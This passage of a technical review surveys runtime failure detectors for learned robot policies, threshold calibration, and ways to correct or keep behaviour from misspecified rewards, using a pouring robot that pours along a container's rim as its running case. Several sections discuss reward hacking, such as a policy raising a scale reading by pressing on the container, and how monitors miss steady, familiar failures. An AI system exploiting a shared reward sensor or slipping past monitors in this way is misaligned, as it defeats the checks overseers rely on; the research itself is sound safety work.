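and the last entry is the smallest total difference that any stretching can achieve. The traces 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 have a difference of zero, since the second is the first at half speed. For the same reason, a 30-second pour can match a six-second one perfectly, so the program should also report how much it had to stretch.

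Orientation data can also produce false deviations. Angles of 200° and −160° describe the same rotation, but subtracting one from the other gives 360°. The Delft traces include angles near both 200° and −200°, so a program that compares the raw numbers could report a large deviation when the glass hardly moved.

A *hidden Markov model* handles speed differently. It divides the task into stages that the program cannot observe directly, such as approaching, tilting and pouring. Each stage $z_t$ has a typical range of sensor readings $x_t$ and a probability of leading to the next stage. The probability of a whole recording is a sum over every possible sequence of stages:

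$$p(x_{1:T})=\sum_{z_{1:T}}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,p(x_t\mid z_t)$$

A recording counts as an anomaly if the model assigns it a low probability. Staying in one stage a little longer lowers that probability only slightly, so the model tolerates modest changes of speed.

A group at Georgia Tech used such a model to monitor a robot that feeds people, giving it four hand-designed features from three kinds of sensor. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, replaced it with a neural network that takes 17 raw signals, including the force on the spoon's handle, sound from a microphone on the wrist, joint torque and the position of the person's mouth. The network is an *autoencoder*, which compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Because it trains only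 on normal runs, it reconstructs unfamiliar readings badly.

For each signal $d$, the network produces an expected value $\mu_{t,d}$ and an expected spread $\sigma_{t,d}$. The anomaly score is the negative log-probability of the actual readings:

$$s_t=\frac12\sum_{d=1}^{17}\left[\frac{(x_{t,d}-\mu_{t,d})^2}{\sigma_{t,d}^2}+\log\!\left(2\pi\sigma_{t,d}^2\right)\right]$$

If the force on the spoon is 0.6 N higher than expected and the usual spread at that stage is 0.2 N, the first term is 9. If the spread is 0.6 N, as it might be when the spoon touches the mouth, the term is only 1. The alarm threshold also varies, because even normal runs score higher at some stages than at others. A second model predicts the normal score from the compressed state, and the robot raises an alarm when the actual score exceeds the prediction by a fixed margin.

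Park and colleagues tested this on 1,555 feeding runs with 24 able-bodied participants and 12 types of anomaly. The AUROC was .871, .044 higher than with the hidden Markov model. Using all 17 signals instead of the four hand-designed features raised the AUROC by .064, so the features left out useful information.

A similar detector would suit pouring. It could learn that a force peak is normal when the first liquid lands but unusual five seconds into the pour. Including torque would help, because the detector could stop the robot when readings are unusual, such as those from the collisions in Xie and Zhang's study. However, an autoencoder trained on a policy's habitual rim pours would learn to reconstruct them, so it might not flag them as unusual.

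### Detectors for learned policies

Newer detectors also examine the policy's planned actions. If a policy plans a chunk of eight actions and executes four, the other four cover the same moments as the first half of the next plan. Agia describes Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024. Sentinel includes a test, STAC, that measures how much the plans differ where they overlap.

Comparing one planned movement with the next would not work, because a diffusion policy may pick a different side of an obstacle each time. STAC therefore samples many plans at each point and compares their distributions. If 60% of the plans go left both times, the distributions agree even if two individual plans do not. Let $\bar\pi$ be the old distribution over the shared moments, $\tilde\pi$ the new one, $\hat D$ a statistical distance and $k$ the number of actions executed per plan. After $j$ rounds, the score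 is

$$\eta=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

STAC caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes in a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box. But it caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policies mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing. A practised rim pour is steady in this sense. STAC also can't be applied to the Delft policy, which chooses one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans.

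STAC's results depend heavily on the policy. *SAFE* (2025) tested a ten-sample version on VLAs carrying out unfamiliar simulated tasks. This version's AUROC was .85 with one VLA, the best of all the methods, and .48 with another, no better than guessing. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found STAC too slow for their physical robots. With 256 samples it took 1.45 seconds per decision, and in nearly all their simulated tests the alarm came after an average successful run would have finished.

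Xu and colleagues' own method, FAIL-Detect, looks for unfamiliar observations instead. In its most consistent version, a network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. Unfamiliar observations end up far from the centre of that noise, and the squared distance is the score, which takes about 0.04 seconds to compute. Results are given as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, for which guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real towel tasks, but these figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever of several scores did best in each test. The learned scores also sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

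Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, require two signs of trouble before their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm. The first is an unfamiliar observation. One network $g$ gives random but fixed outputs, and another, $f_\theta$, learns to match them on observations from successful rollouts. The gap between them,

$$s(O_t)=\lVert f_\theta(O_t)-g(O_t)\rVert,$$

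is small for familiar observations $O_t$ and usually large for new ones.

FIPER also requires uncertainty in the policy's planned actions, which it measures by their entropy. Suppose half of the sampled plans move the hand 10 cm to the left and half move it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because there are two options. If the plans were spread evenly over the whole 20 cm, in eight bins, the variance would fall to about 33 cm² and the entropy would rise to 3 bits. Variance would make the second policy look more certain, although it has no clear plan.

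FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps. Römer and colleagues found that summing over the whole run, as STAC does, mostly identifies failures by their length, because failed runs tend to last longer. Across five tasks, FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 68% for STAC and 69% for the FAIL-Detect score. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all three might do worse on a new one.

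The detector in *SAFE* is a small network trained on both successful and failed runs to estimate, from the VLA's internal signals, how likely a run is to fail. The reasoning is that a general-purpose robot will constantly meet new tasks, so treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is too strict. On simulated tasks left out of training, the detector's AUROC averaged .78, against .74 for the best alternative. In two of the published examples, it raised the alarm after the robot had missed an object and gone on to the placing movement.

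A network trained on labelled failures learns its definition of failure from the labels. If someone labels rim pours as failures, the network can learn to recognise them even when the policy pours that way every time. If the labels come from a scale and rim pours pass its check, the network learns to classify them as safe.

### Setting the threshold

All these scores need a threshold, and *conformal prediction* is a way to choose one with a known rate of false alarms. Suppose an engineer has 50 successful calibration runs and will accept a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. The engineer takes the highest score from each run, since one high score is enough to raise an alarm, and sorts the 50 results. The threshold is the result with rank

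$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 51\times 0.95\rceil=49,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $\alpha$ the accepted rate. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places among the other 50. Only two of those places are above the 49th score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. With the 48th score as the threshold, it could be 3/51, or 5.9%.

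Agia calibrated STAC for a physical chair-pushing robot on ten runs, using the 95th percentile. The ranking argument does not support a 5% limit with so few runs, because the formula requires the 11th smallest score and there are only ten. The lowest rate that ten runs can support is 1/11, or about 9%.

The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Any one set of 50 has about a 28% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 3% chance of giving one above 10%.

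A single threshold can be too loose at the start of a run, when scores are usually low. Xu and colleagues therefore use a band with an upper edge of $\mu_t+h_t$, the average score at time $t$ plus a margin. They preserve the guarantee by setting the margin so that entire successful runs stay below the edge. A separate 5% threshold at every step would lose the guarantee. If the scores at the 22 steps of a Delft pour were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{22}$, or 68%. Real scores are correlated between steps, so the true rate would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

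FIPER's best results came from a step-by-step threshold of this kind, which caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With a band calibrated on whole runs, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs, still above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues had allowed. This is probably because some test runs took place in deliberately changed scenes, while the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration. Römer and colleagues had also used the same runs to train the observation score and to set its threshold, which the proof does not allow.

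The guarantee limits false alarms and promises nothing about catching failures. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

The threshold also accepts any unwanted behaviour that is common in the calibration set. Suppose the engineer counts a pour as successful when the scale reaches the target, and ten of the 50 calibration runs are rim pours with higher anomaly scores than all the others. The threshold, which is the 49th smallest score, then comes from a rim pour. A new rim pour has a 2/11 chance of exceeding it, so the detector misses 82% of them. With no rim pours in the set, it would catch nearly all of them. Someone should therefore watch the calibration runs before they are used, which takes only minutes for 50 pours of a few seconds each.

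### What video-language monitors add and miss

A written task description can itself serve as the reference if a model can compare it with a video. The other half of Sentinel gives GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, the task description, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks it whether the robot is failing. Agia included this monitor to catch failures that STAC misses, in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing or stalls. In two simulated tasks where most failures were of these kinds, adding a vision-language model raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

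GPT-4o needs video that shows how the scene changes. With a single image, it flagged every successful run in the box-closing task. With video, it passed 91% of successes and caught 77% of failures, and the failures it missed tended to be visually subtle. STAC already caught 99% of failures in that task, so adding GPT-4o caught very few more, and it raised false alarms from 6% to 13%. In 20 trials with the physical chair-pushing robot, the two monitors together caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of the ten successes. STAC alone caught eight of the failures, and GPT-4o alone caught nine.

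GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. A fast pour in the Delft study lasts 5.5 seconds, so any spill would have happened before the answer arrived. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but a thin stream on the wrong side of a rim is a small detail in a video. Reward models that also use video could barely detect which of two drawers a robot had opened.

Speed matters less when recordings are sorted afterwards, as in the automatic labelling that van Buuren and colleagues suggest. A model prompted to check only whether the container is full would pass many rim pours. Prompting it to check whether any liquid touched the edge would catch more of them, but someone has to think of that condition first. Asking it to describe anything unusual about the pour would require less foresight, although the model would then have to rely on its own standard for a usual pour.

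### False alarms on harmless variation

Many detectors mistake a success for a failure when the robot's method or the scene is unfamiliar. When Agia changed the size of the box, detectors that compared camera images with earlier ones flagged every successful run. STAC correctly accepted 93% of them because the policy's plans stayed consistent.

Xu and colleagues had similar trouble on their physical robots. They calibrated the detectors on ordinary scenes and then crumpled the towel or changed its colour. Some detectors flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. They point out that these successes were often slow or jittery, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That may be right, but it replaces a task condition with a judgement about quality made after the results are in. If smoothness matters, the success test should include it from the beginning.

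FIPER raises fewer false alarms when both scores must be high to trigger one. With the step-by-step thresholds, it passed 65% of successes under this rule and only 5% when either high score was enough. However, requiring both means missing failures that raise only one score. A habitual rim pour would probably raise neither, since both the scene and the plan are familiar to the policy.

False alarms matter more as robots improve. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 pours go wrong. A detector that catches 91% of failures and flags 35% of successes gives 18 correct alarms and 343 false ones, so only 5% of its alarms are real. If it flagged 5% of successes, there would be 49 false alarms and 27% of all alarms would be real. That rate might be acceptable if an alarm only marks a recording for later review, but it would be a nuisance if every alarm stopped the arm mid-pour.

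An engineer can reduce the work of reviewing flagged recordings by having a program group them by their features, then watching a few from each group to decide which groups matter. Forty pours from the left and forty along the rim would then need two decisions instead of eighty.

### When the detector and the reward share a sensor

The Delft study used the same scale to determine the reward for liquid, check whether a pour had reached its target and record the force trace of every behaviour. If the robot had learned to raise the reading by leaning on the container, all three would have been wrong.

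Suppose a glass loses 100 g, of which 75 g goes into the container, while the glass presses on the rim with a force equivalent to 30 g. The scale reads 105 g, so a detector that checks only whether the reading reaches 100 g accepts the pour. The mass balance (the glass's loss minus the scale reading) is −5 g, small enough to look like noise. After the glass moves away, the scale reads 75 g and the balance is 25 g. The 30 g difference is the false weight from the glass pressing on the rim.

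Van Buuren's logs include the hand's position, so the team could calculate where the glass's lip was when the force settled and check whether the glass was still at the rim.

A second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Another scale under the same container would register the same push, and a network trained to predict the scale reading from video would learn to reproduce the scale's errors. Catching the spilled liquid in a tray and weighing it would provide separate evidence, as would weighing the glass before and after the pour. If engineers add one of these measurements to the reward, the policy may learn to exploit it too, so they need to keep at least one other measurement out of the reward for checking.

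## Correcting the specification or keeping the behaviour

An engineer who finds a robot pouring along a container's rim can change the task specification and retrain the robot, or keep the policy in case somebody needs it for another job.

The best argument for correcting the specification is that its fault remains after the policy that exposed it is replaced. If a reward ranks rim pours above clean pours, every robot trained on it may learn to pour along the rim, and stronger learners are more likely to. Anyone who wants clean rims can write a separate reward for cleaning them and get a robot that does the job properly.

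The best argument for keeping the policy is that nobody can foresee every task a robot will meet. The training is already done, and a movement that spoils one task may help the robot learn the next. Correction can also remove a method that people would have been happy with, such as pushing a can that every demonstrator lifted.

### A reward as evidence of what its author wanted

People who leave a condition out of a reward usually don't know that they have. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. Designers choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the scenes they have in mind, so it is good evidence about what they want in those scenes but weak evidence about what they want in others.

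"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass, but doesn't think of lava. Where there is no lava, a reward that ignores it and one that forbids it lead to the same path, so her choice of the first doesn't show that she would let the robot drive through lava.

Suppose the true value of a rollout is $w^\top\phi$, a weighted sum of features $\phi$ such as grams poured and seconds of contact. The author writes the weights $\tilde w$ with a training scene $\tilde M$ in mind, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features when a robot follows the written reward in that scene. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

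$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone looks at the written reward, and $\beta$ is higher for authors who are better at choosing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the author could have written, so the fraction is the probability that someone who wanted $w$ would have written this reward.

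An invented pouring example shows why the training scene matters. A robot pours liquid from one glass into a narrower one, and the only uncertainty is whether the glasses may touch. The robot delivers 100 g if it rests its glass on the other's rim and 80 g if it hovers above it. Each 100 g is worth one point, and contact subtracts either nothing or half a point, with equal prior probability. The reward designer could have rewarded liquid alone or also penalised contact, and chose liquid alone. Let $\beta$ be 5.

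If the author had only a wide bowl in mind, neither reward would have led to contact, so the probability that contact is acceptable stays at 50%. If the author had the narrow glass in mind, the reward for liquid alone would have led to contact. An author who didn't mind contact would choose that reward with probability $e^{5}/(e^{5}+e^{4})$, or 73%, and one who did mind would choose it with probability $e^{2.5}/(e^{2.5}+e^{4})$, or 18%. The probability that contact is acceptable then rises to 80%.

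| | Author had a wide bowl in mind | Author had the narrow glass in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that contact is acceptable | 50% | 80% |
| Expected value of resting on the rim | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Expected value of hovering | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The robot should hover in the first case and rest on the rim in the second, even though the reward is the same in both.

According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a more cautious robot can choose the action with the best worst case, or compare each state with a familiar baseline, rather than average over the possible rewards. Resting on the rim is worth 0.5 at worst and hovering 0.8, so the cautious robot hovers in both cases. If contact was harmless, this caution wastes 20 g a pour.

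Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world and report that it did much better than following the written reward literally. In one version, two sensors that had always given matching readings of what counted as a target began to differ, and the written reward used only one of them. The robot that followed the written reward went where that sensor indicated a target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors indicated. A pouring robot with a scale and a camera could likewise prefer pours that both register as full.

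The true reward can also include things the engineer had no way to reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of rewards an engineer can write. This is usually the case in pouring, where the engineer can reward only a scale reading but also cares about spills on the table.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training scene. The Delft robot poured along the rim during training. If a clean pour would have earned more reward but training failed to find it, the method does no harm, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the robot as nearly optimal and would calculate $\tilde\phi$ from clean pours. But if contact with the rim did earn more, the rim pour would count as evidence that the team accepted contact, as in the narrow-glass case. Inverse reward design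 is therefore better suited to faults that appear in new scenes than to faults that went unnoticed in training.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

A robot that isn't sure what people want can also ask them, if it can work out what to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to work this out from how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If a person always keeps a cup upright, its tilt will hardly vary. If the cup passes a laptop at 5 cm in one demonstration and 40 cm in the next, the person probably wasn't attending to that distance.

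A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and compare the variance in the real demonstrations with that of each simulated group. A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It learns from the old and new demonstrations together, giving the new ones more influence over the named feature and the old ones more influence over the rest.

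A simulated arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. It started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. Asking about the features with high variance recovered the intended reward faster than asking about random ones, though the advantage was smaller for some pairs of features. When the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, there was little to recover, because movements that satisfied the other three features tended to keep the cup low anyway.

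The evidence from people is weaker. Twelve participants guided a physical Franka arm by hand. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways, which were to ask without comment, to first perform the movement it had learned so far, or to name the neglected feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two requests made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

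These differences were statistically significant, but they came largely from the extra weight that Merker and colleagues gave a feature only when the robot had named it. Without that weighting, naming the feature made the reward worse by 0.017, about the same as the other requests. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The question may still be worth asking, since the weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was concentrating on. But the study doesn't show that the question led people to give better demonstrations.

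The wording caused part of the problem because participants interpreted it differently. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as possible, while others showed how close it could safely come.

### When variation is misleading

The variance rule can go wrong in both directions, as four invented features of a pour show.

| Feature | Ten demonstrations | What the person wants | Result of the rule |
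|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 98 to 102 g | 100 g | Well specified (correct) |
| Height of the glass above the container | 2 to 15 cm | Low, to avoid splashing | Underspecified (correct) |
| Side from which the glass approaches | Left and right | No preference | Underspecified (wrong) |
| Position of the container | Always the same | No preference | Well specified (wrong) |

The approach side varies because the person doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues concede that one can't distinguish this indifference from neglect using demonstrations alone. They rely on the language model to remove irrelevant features, and suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters. In their prompt, they tell the model to discard a feature if its importance is unclear. This spares people pointless questions, but the robot might never ask someone about an unusual preference, such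 as always pouring from the left because of a stiff shoulder.

The container's position is a more serious problem, because the robot treats it as settled and doesn't ask about it. The robot also wouldn't ask about demonstrations that always move coffee around a laptop, even though they are ambiguous, because the distance to the laptop is consistently large.

The rule also needs a list of features in advance. If contact with the rim isn't on the list, the calculation leaves out its variance.

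### Letting people choose between movements

A person who neglected a feature because it was hard to demonstrate may neglect it again in another demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore has the robot produce two movements and lets the person choose between them. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about the weights of well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about those of neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights, usually a pair that differs in a neglected feature.

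Averaged over 20 simulated cases, the learned reward was 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. But if the robot wrongly classes a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it throws away good information and has to learn it again.

Twelve people then answered ten questions per task. The adjusted beliefs and a sentence telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate gains combined. The robot always had the correct list of neglected features in this study. Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature, and one wasn't sure how much priority to give it. The simulations support that concern. With a single neglected feature, results improved at first and then declined, because answers about one feature contain no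 information about how to balance it against the others.

Merker and colleagues also had a physical arm carry a knife across a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The arm was supposed to stay clear of both and keep the blade pointed away from the cat. They compared their method with a version given the correct list of neglected features, with the standard method, and with random questions. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat or the stove, the arm still passed closer to the neglected object with the standard method and with random questions. Their method and the version given the correct list kept the knife away.

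When the demonstrations had neglected blade direction, all four methods performed similarly. The robot drew its questions from a set of simulated movements with many blade directions, so even a random pair was likely to be informative. But few of those movements stayed clear of both the cat and the stove. Targeted questions are therefore most useful when informative comparisons are rare.

The test also shows that a correction can introduce a new proxy. The robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge while the measured distance still seemed safe. A person answering questions about "distance to the stove" would probably be thinking of the edge.

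### Limits, and tasks that are hard to describe

When people already know what they object to, they can state it as a limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

$C(\pi)$ could be the expected number of grams spilled and $d$ the most that people will accept. Unlike a penalty, a limit doesn't require anyone to decide how many grams in the container make up for one gram spilled. But an average limit of 5 g still permits a robot that spills 50 g in one pour out of ten and nothing in the rest. A limit on every pour would rule that out. Both kinds of limit require measuring the spill, which the Delft robot can't do.

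Engineers can also make an unwanted movement impossible. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework. The team's 2025 policy controlled the four joints of the robot's torso separately, while the people who recorded the demonstrations had only two torso controls. The 2026 policy uses the same two controls, so it can't command a posture that no demonstrator could have reached. On ten tasks that the team reviewed in both years, falls accounted for 7.2 failed attempts in 2025 and 4.5 in 2026. The counts are fractional because an attempt that failed for several reasons was split among them. The team also changed much else, so the new controls may not explain the whole drop.

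Some tasks are hard to specify with either limits or formulas. A good apple peel is thin, continuous and free of gouges, and people may weigh those qualities differently. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for a real arm on 50 to 200 demonstrations, then fine-tuned it using human ratings. An expert labelled the thickness of the peel every half second and gave each whole peel a score from 0 to 9. One network learned to predict a weighted combination of the two, and a second learned small corrections to the original policy, with more weight on highly rated steps.

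The table gives successes in five trials, where a score above 3 counts as a success, and the average score.

| Ratings used for fine-tuning | Apples | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5, score 3.8 | 4 of 5, score 5.9 |
| Thickness only | 2 of 5, score 3.8 | 3 of 5, score 4.0 |
| Whole peel only | 0 of 5, score 1.4 | 3 of 5, score 4.4 |
| Both | 5 of 5, score 7.1 | 5 of 5, score 7.3 |

Fine-tuning on only one of the expert's two kinds of rating never increased the number of successes, and on apples, fine-tuning on the whole-peel ratings alone ruined the policy. Correcting part of a specification can therefore do more harm than leaving it alone. But five trials are few. Even if fine-tuning on both ratings had no effect on apples, there would be a 22% chance that both failures occurred in the original policy's trials.

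The ratings also reflect one expert's standard, and Lin and colleagues chose by hand how to convert labels into rewards for each kind of produce. A cook who prefers thick, fast peeling would need new labels.

### Keeping what training produced

Van Buuren and colleagues want to keep failed policies as starting points for other tasks. They produce these policies by changing the weights of the reward, which they consider a more targeted way to explore than adding noise to the robot's actions. They also consider the training time acceptable, because most of it still went to settings that produced the intended pour.

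They do not report training any of the kept policies for a new task. A fair test would train robots to clean a rim, starting some from the rim-pouring policy, some from an ordinary pouring policy and some from scratch, and count the attempts each group needed. The comparison with the ordinary policy is important because that policy can also already hold a glass over a container. If robots starting from it learned to clean rims just as quickly, having learned to pour over the rim would have given no advantage.

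Whether it is worthwhile to keep policies for reuse depends on why they were trained. The Delft team trained 75 policies, 72 more than the baseline of three. If a kept policy saved half a training run on each new task, it would take 144 new tasks to make up for the extra 72 runs. But engineers tuning a reward produce failed policies anyway, without extra training runs, so for them a single successful reuse would be worthwhile.

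Other researchers have collected varied behaviours deliberately and then tested the collection. In 2015, Cully, Clune and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites on a simulated six-legged robot. The algorithm sorts policies into cells according to how they move, in this case by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, and keeps the best policy in each cell:

$$\pi_c=\arg\max_{\pi\,:\,b(\pi)\in c} f(\pi)$$

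Here $b(\pi)$ describes the movement, $c$ is a cell and $f(\pi)$ measures performance. The search produced about 13,000 ways of walking. When the researchers damaged the physical robot, it tried promising gaits from the collection and usually found a working one within two minutes.

For pouring, the cells could be defined by how far the lip of the glass stays from the container's centre and how strongly it oscillates. A rim pour would then compete only with other rim pours, and the algorithm would keep the best one even if every clean pour scored higher. Cully and colleagues chose their measures of movement before the search, with a definite use in mind, whereas the Delft team named the uses after watching the robot.

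Lehman, Clune and colleagues later gathered surprising results from similar evolutionary experiments. In one, researchers had disabled the gripper of a robot arm that was supposed to move a box. The arm learned to hit the box so that the gripper was forced open and closed around it. This was a real solution, at least in simulation. Many of the other surprises came from errors in the simulator or in the measure of success. A collection of odd behaviours will probably include both real solutions and results of such errors, and we can't tell them apart by novelty alone.

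### Recovery that nobody demonstrated

The most appealing case for keeping an unplanned behaviour comes from Larchenko and colleagues. They report that their policy often tries again after a mistake, although they gave it no demonstrations of recovery. After dropping a beetroot, it picked the beetroot up and continued. After putting a bin down too early, it placed a can directly inside, skipping the usual step of picking up the bin. Their single-task policies from 2025 didn't try to recover, and one trained on many tasks did so hesitantly. They attribute the improvement to training on 100 tasks instead of 50, which gave the policy more movements and situations to draw on.

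The demonstrations may have included a few recoveries. Elsewhere in the same report, the team says they contain "almost no recoveries" and explains how it labelled retries in the recordings. A hand-written rule also reopens the gripper when it has closed completely at a stage where demonstrators rarely closed it, since that usually means a missed grasp. Some retries therefore begin with a step an engineer programmed. The work was done entirely in simulation, and the team doesn't report how often the robot tried to recover or how often it succeeded.

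Even so, few people would want to train this behaviour away. Anyone asked beforehand whether a robot should pick up a dropped beetroot would probably say yes, so recovery is part of the intended task even though nobody demonstrated it. They would say no to a rim pour that wets the table.

The same team tried to correct another unplanned behaviour, in which its 2025 policy often stopped before finishing a task. It traced many of these failures to recordings in which the operator had kept moving after completing the task, so for 2026 it trimmed the recordings to end at the moment of success. Failures involving the wrong order of actions fell from 13.0 to 6.7 on the ten reviewed tasks, although better labels for the stages of each task may also have helped.

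### What the choice depends on

Larchenko and colleagues could treat recovery and stopping early differently because the challenge defines success independently of how the robot moves. Recovery helped the robot reach the goal, whereas stopping early prevented it from doing so. The Delft team had no such test for the new jobs it proposed. Somebody would have to specify how much residue may remain, how much water the robot may use and how hard it may press to turn a rim pour into rim cleaning. Keeping a behaviour for a new purpose therefore requires a new specification, which could also be incomplete.

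It also matters who decides what a behaviour is for. The Delft researchers labelled their own policies, and a single expert defined a good peel. In the studies on targeted questions, a language model judged what a typical person would care about. The owner of a kitchen may disagree with all of them. A sweeping pour can reasonably be called "watering" in a garden, but it is a spill in a kitchen. A label should therefore record the conditions in which the behaviour is useful as well as what it resembles.

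Mistakes do much more harm on a physical robot. A movement that wastes a few seconds of computing in simulation can break a glass on a real arm. In a chain of robots that teach one another, the movement can also grow, as the sawing stroke did, along with the forces on the arms. Merker and colleagues showed people their pairs of movements in simulation because running arbitrary movements on hardware is unsafe. They considered filtering out the dangerous ones, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward learned from their answers tends to overrate behaviour they would reject.

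This favours exploring in simulation, where a robot can try bad movements and people can judge them safely. Correction can also be easier there, as when re-rendered videos removed the reward for opening the wrong drawer. A kept policy can stay in a simulated library, using very few resources, until someone has a use for it. Before it runs on a real arm, it should meet limits on force and spillage written for the new job, because the pouring reward that produced it included neither limit.
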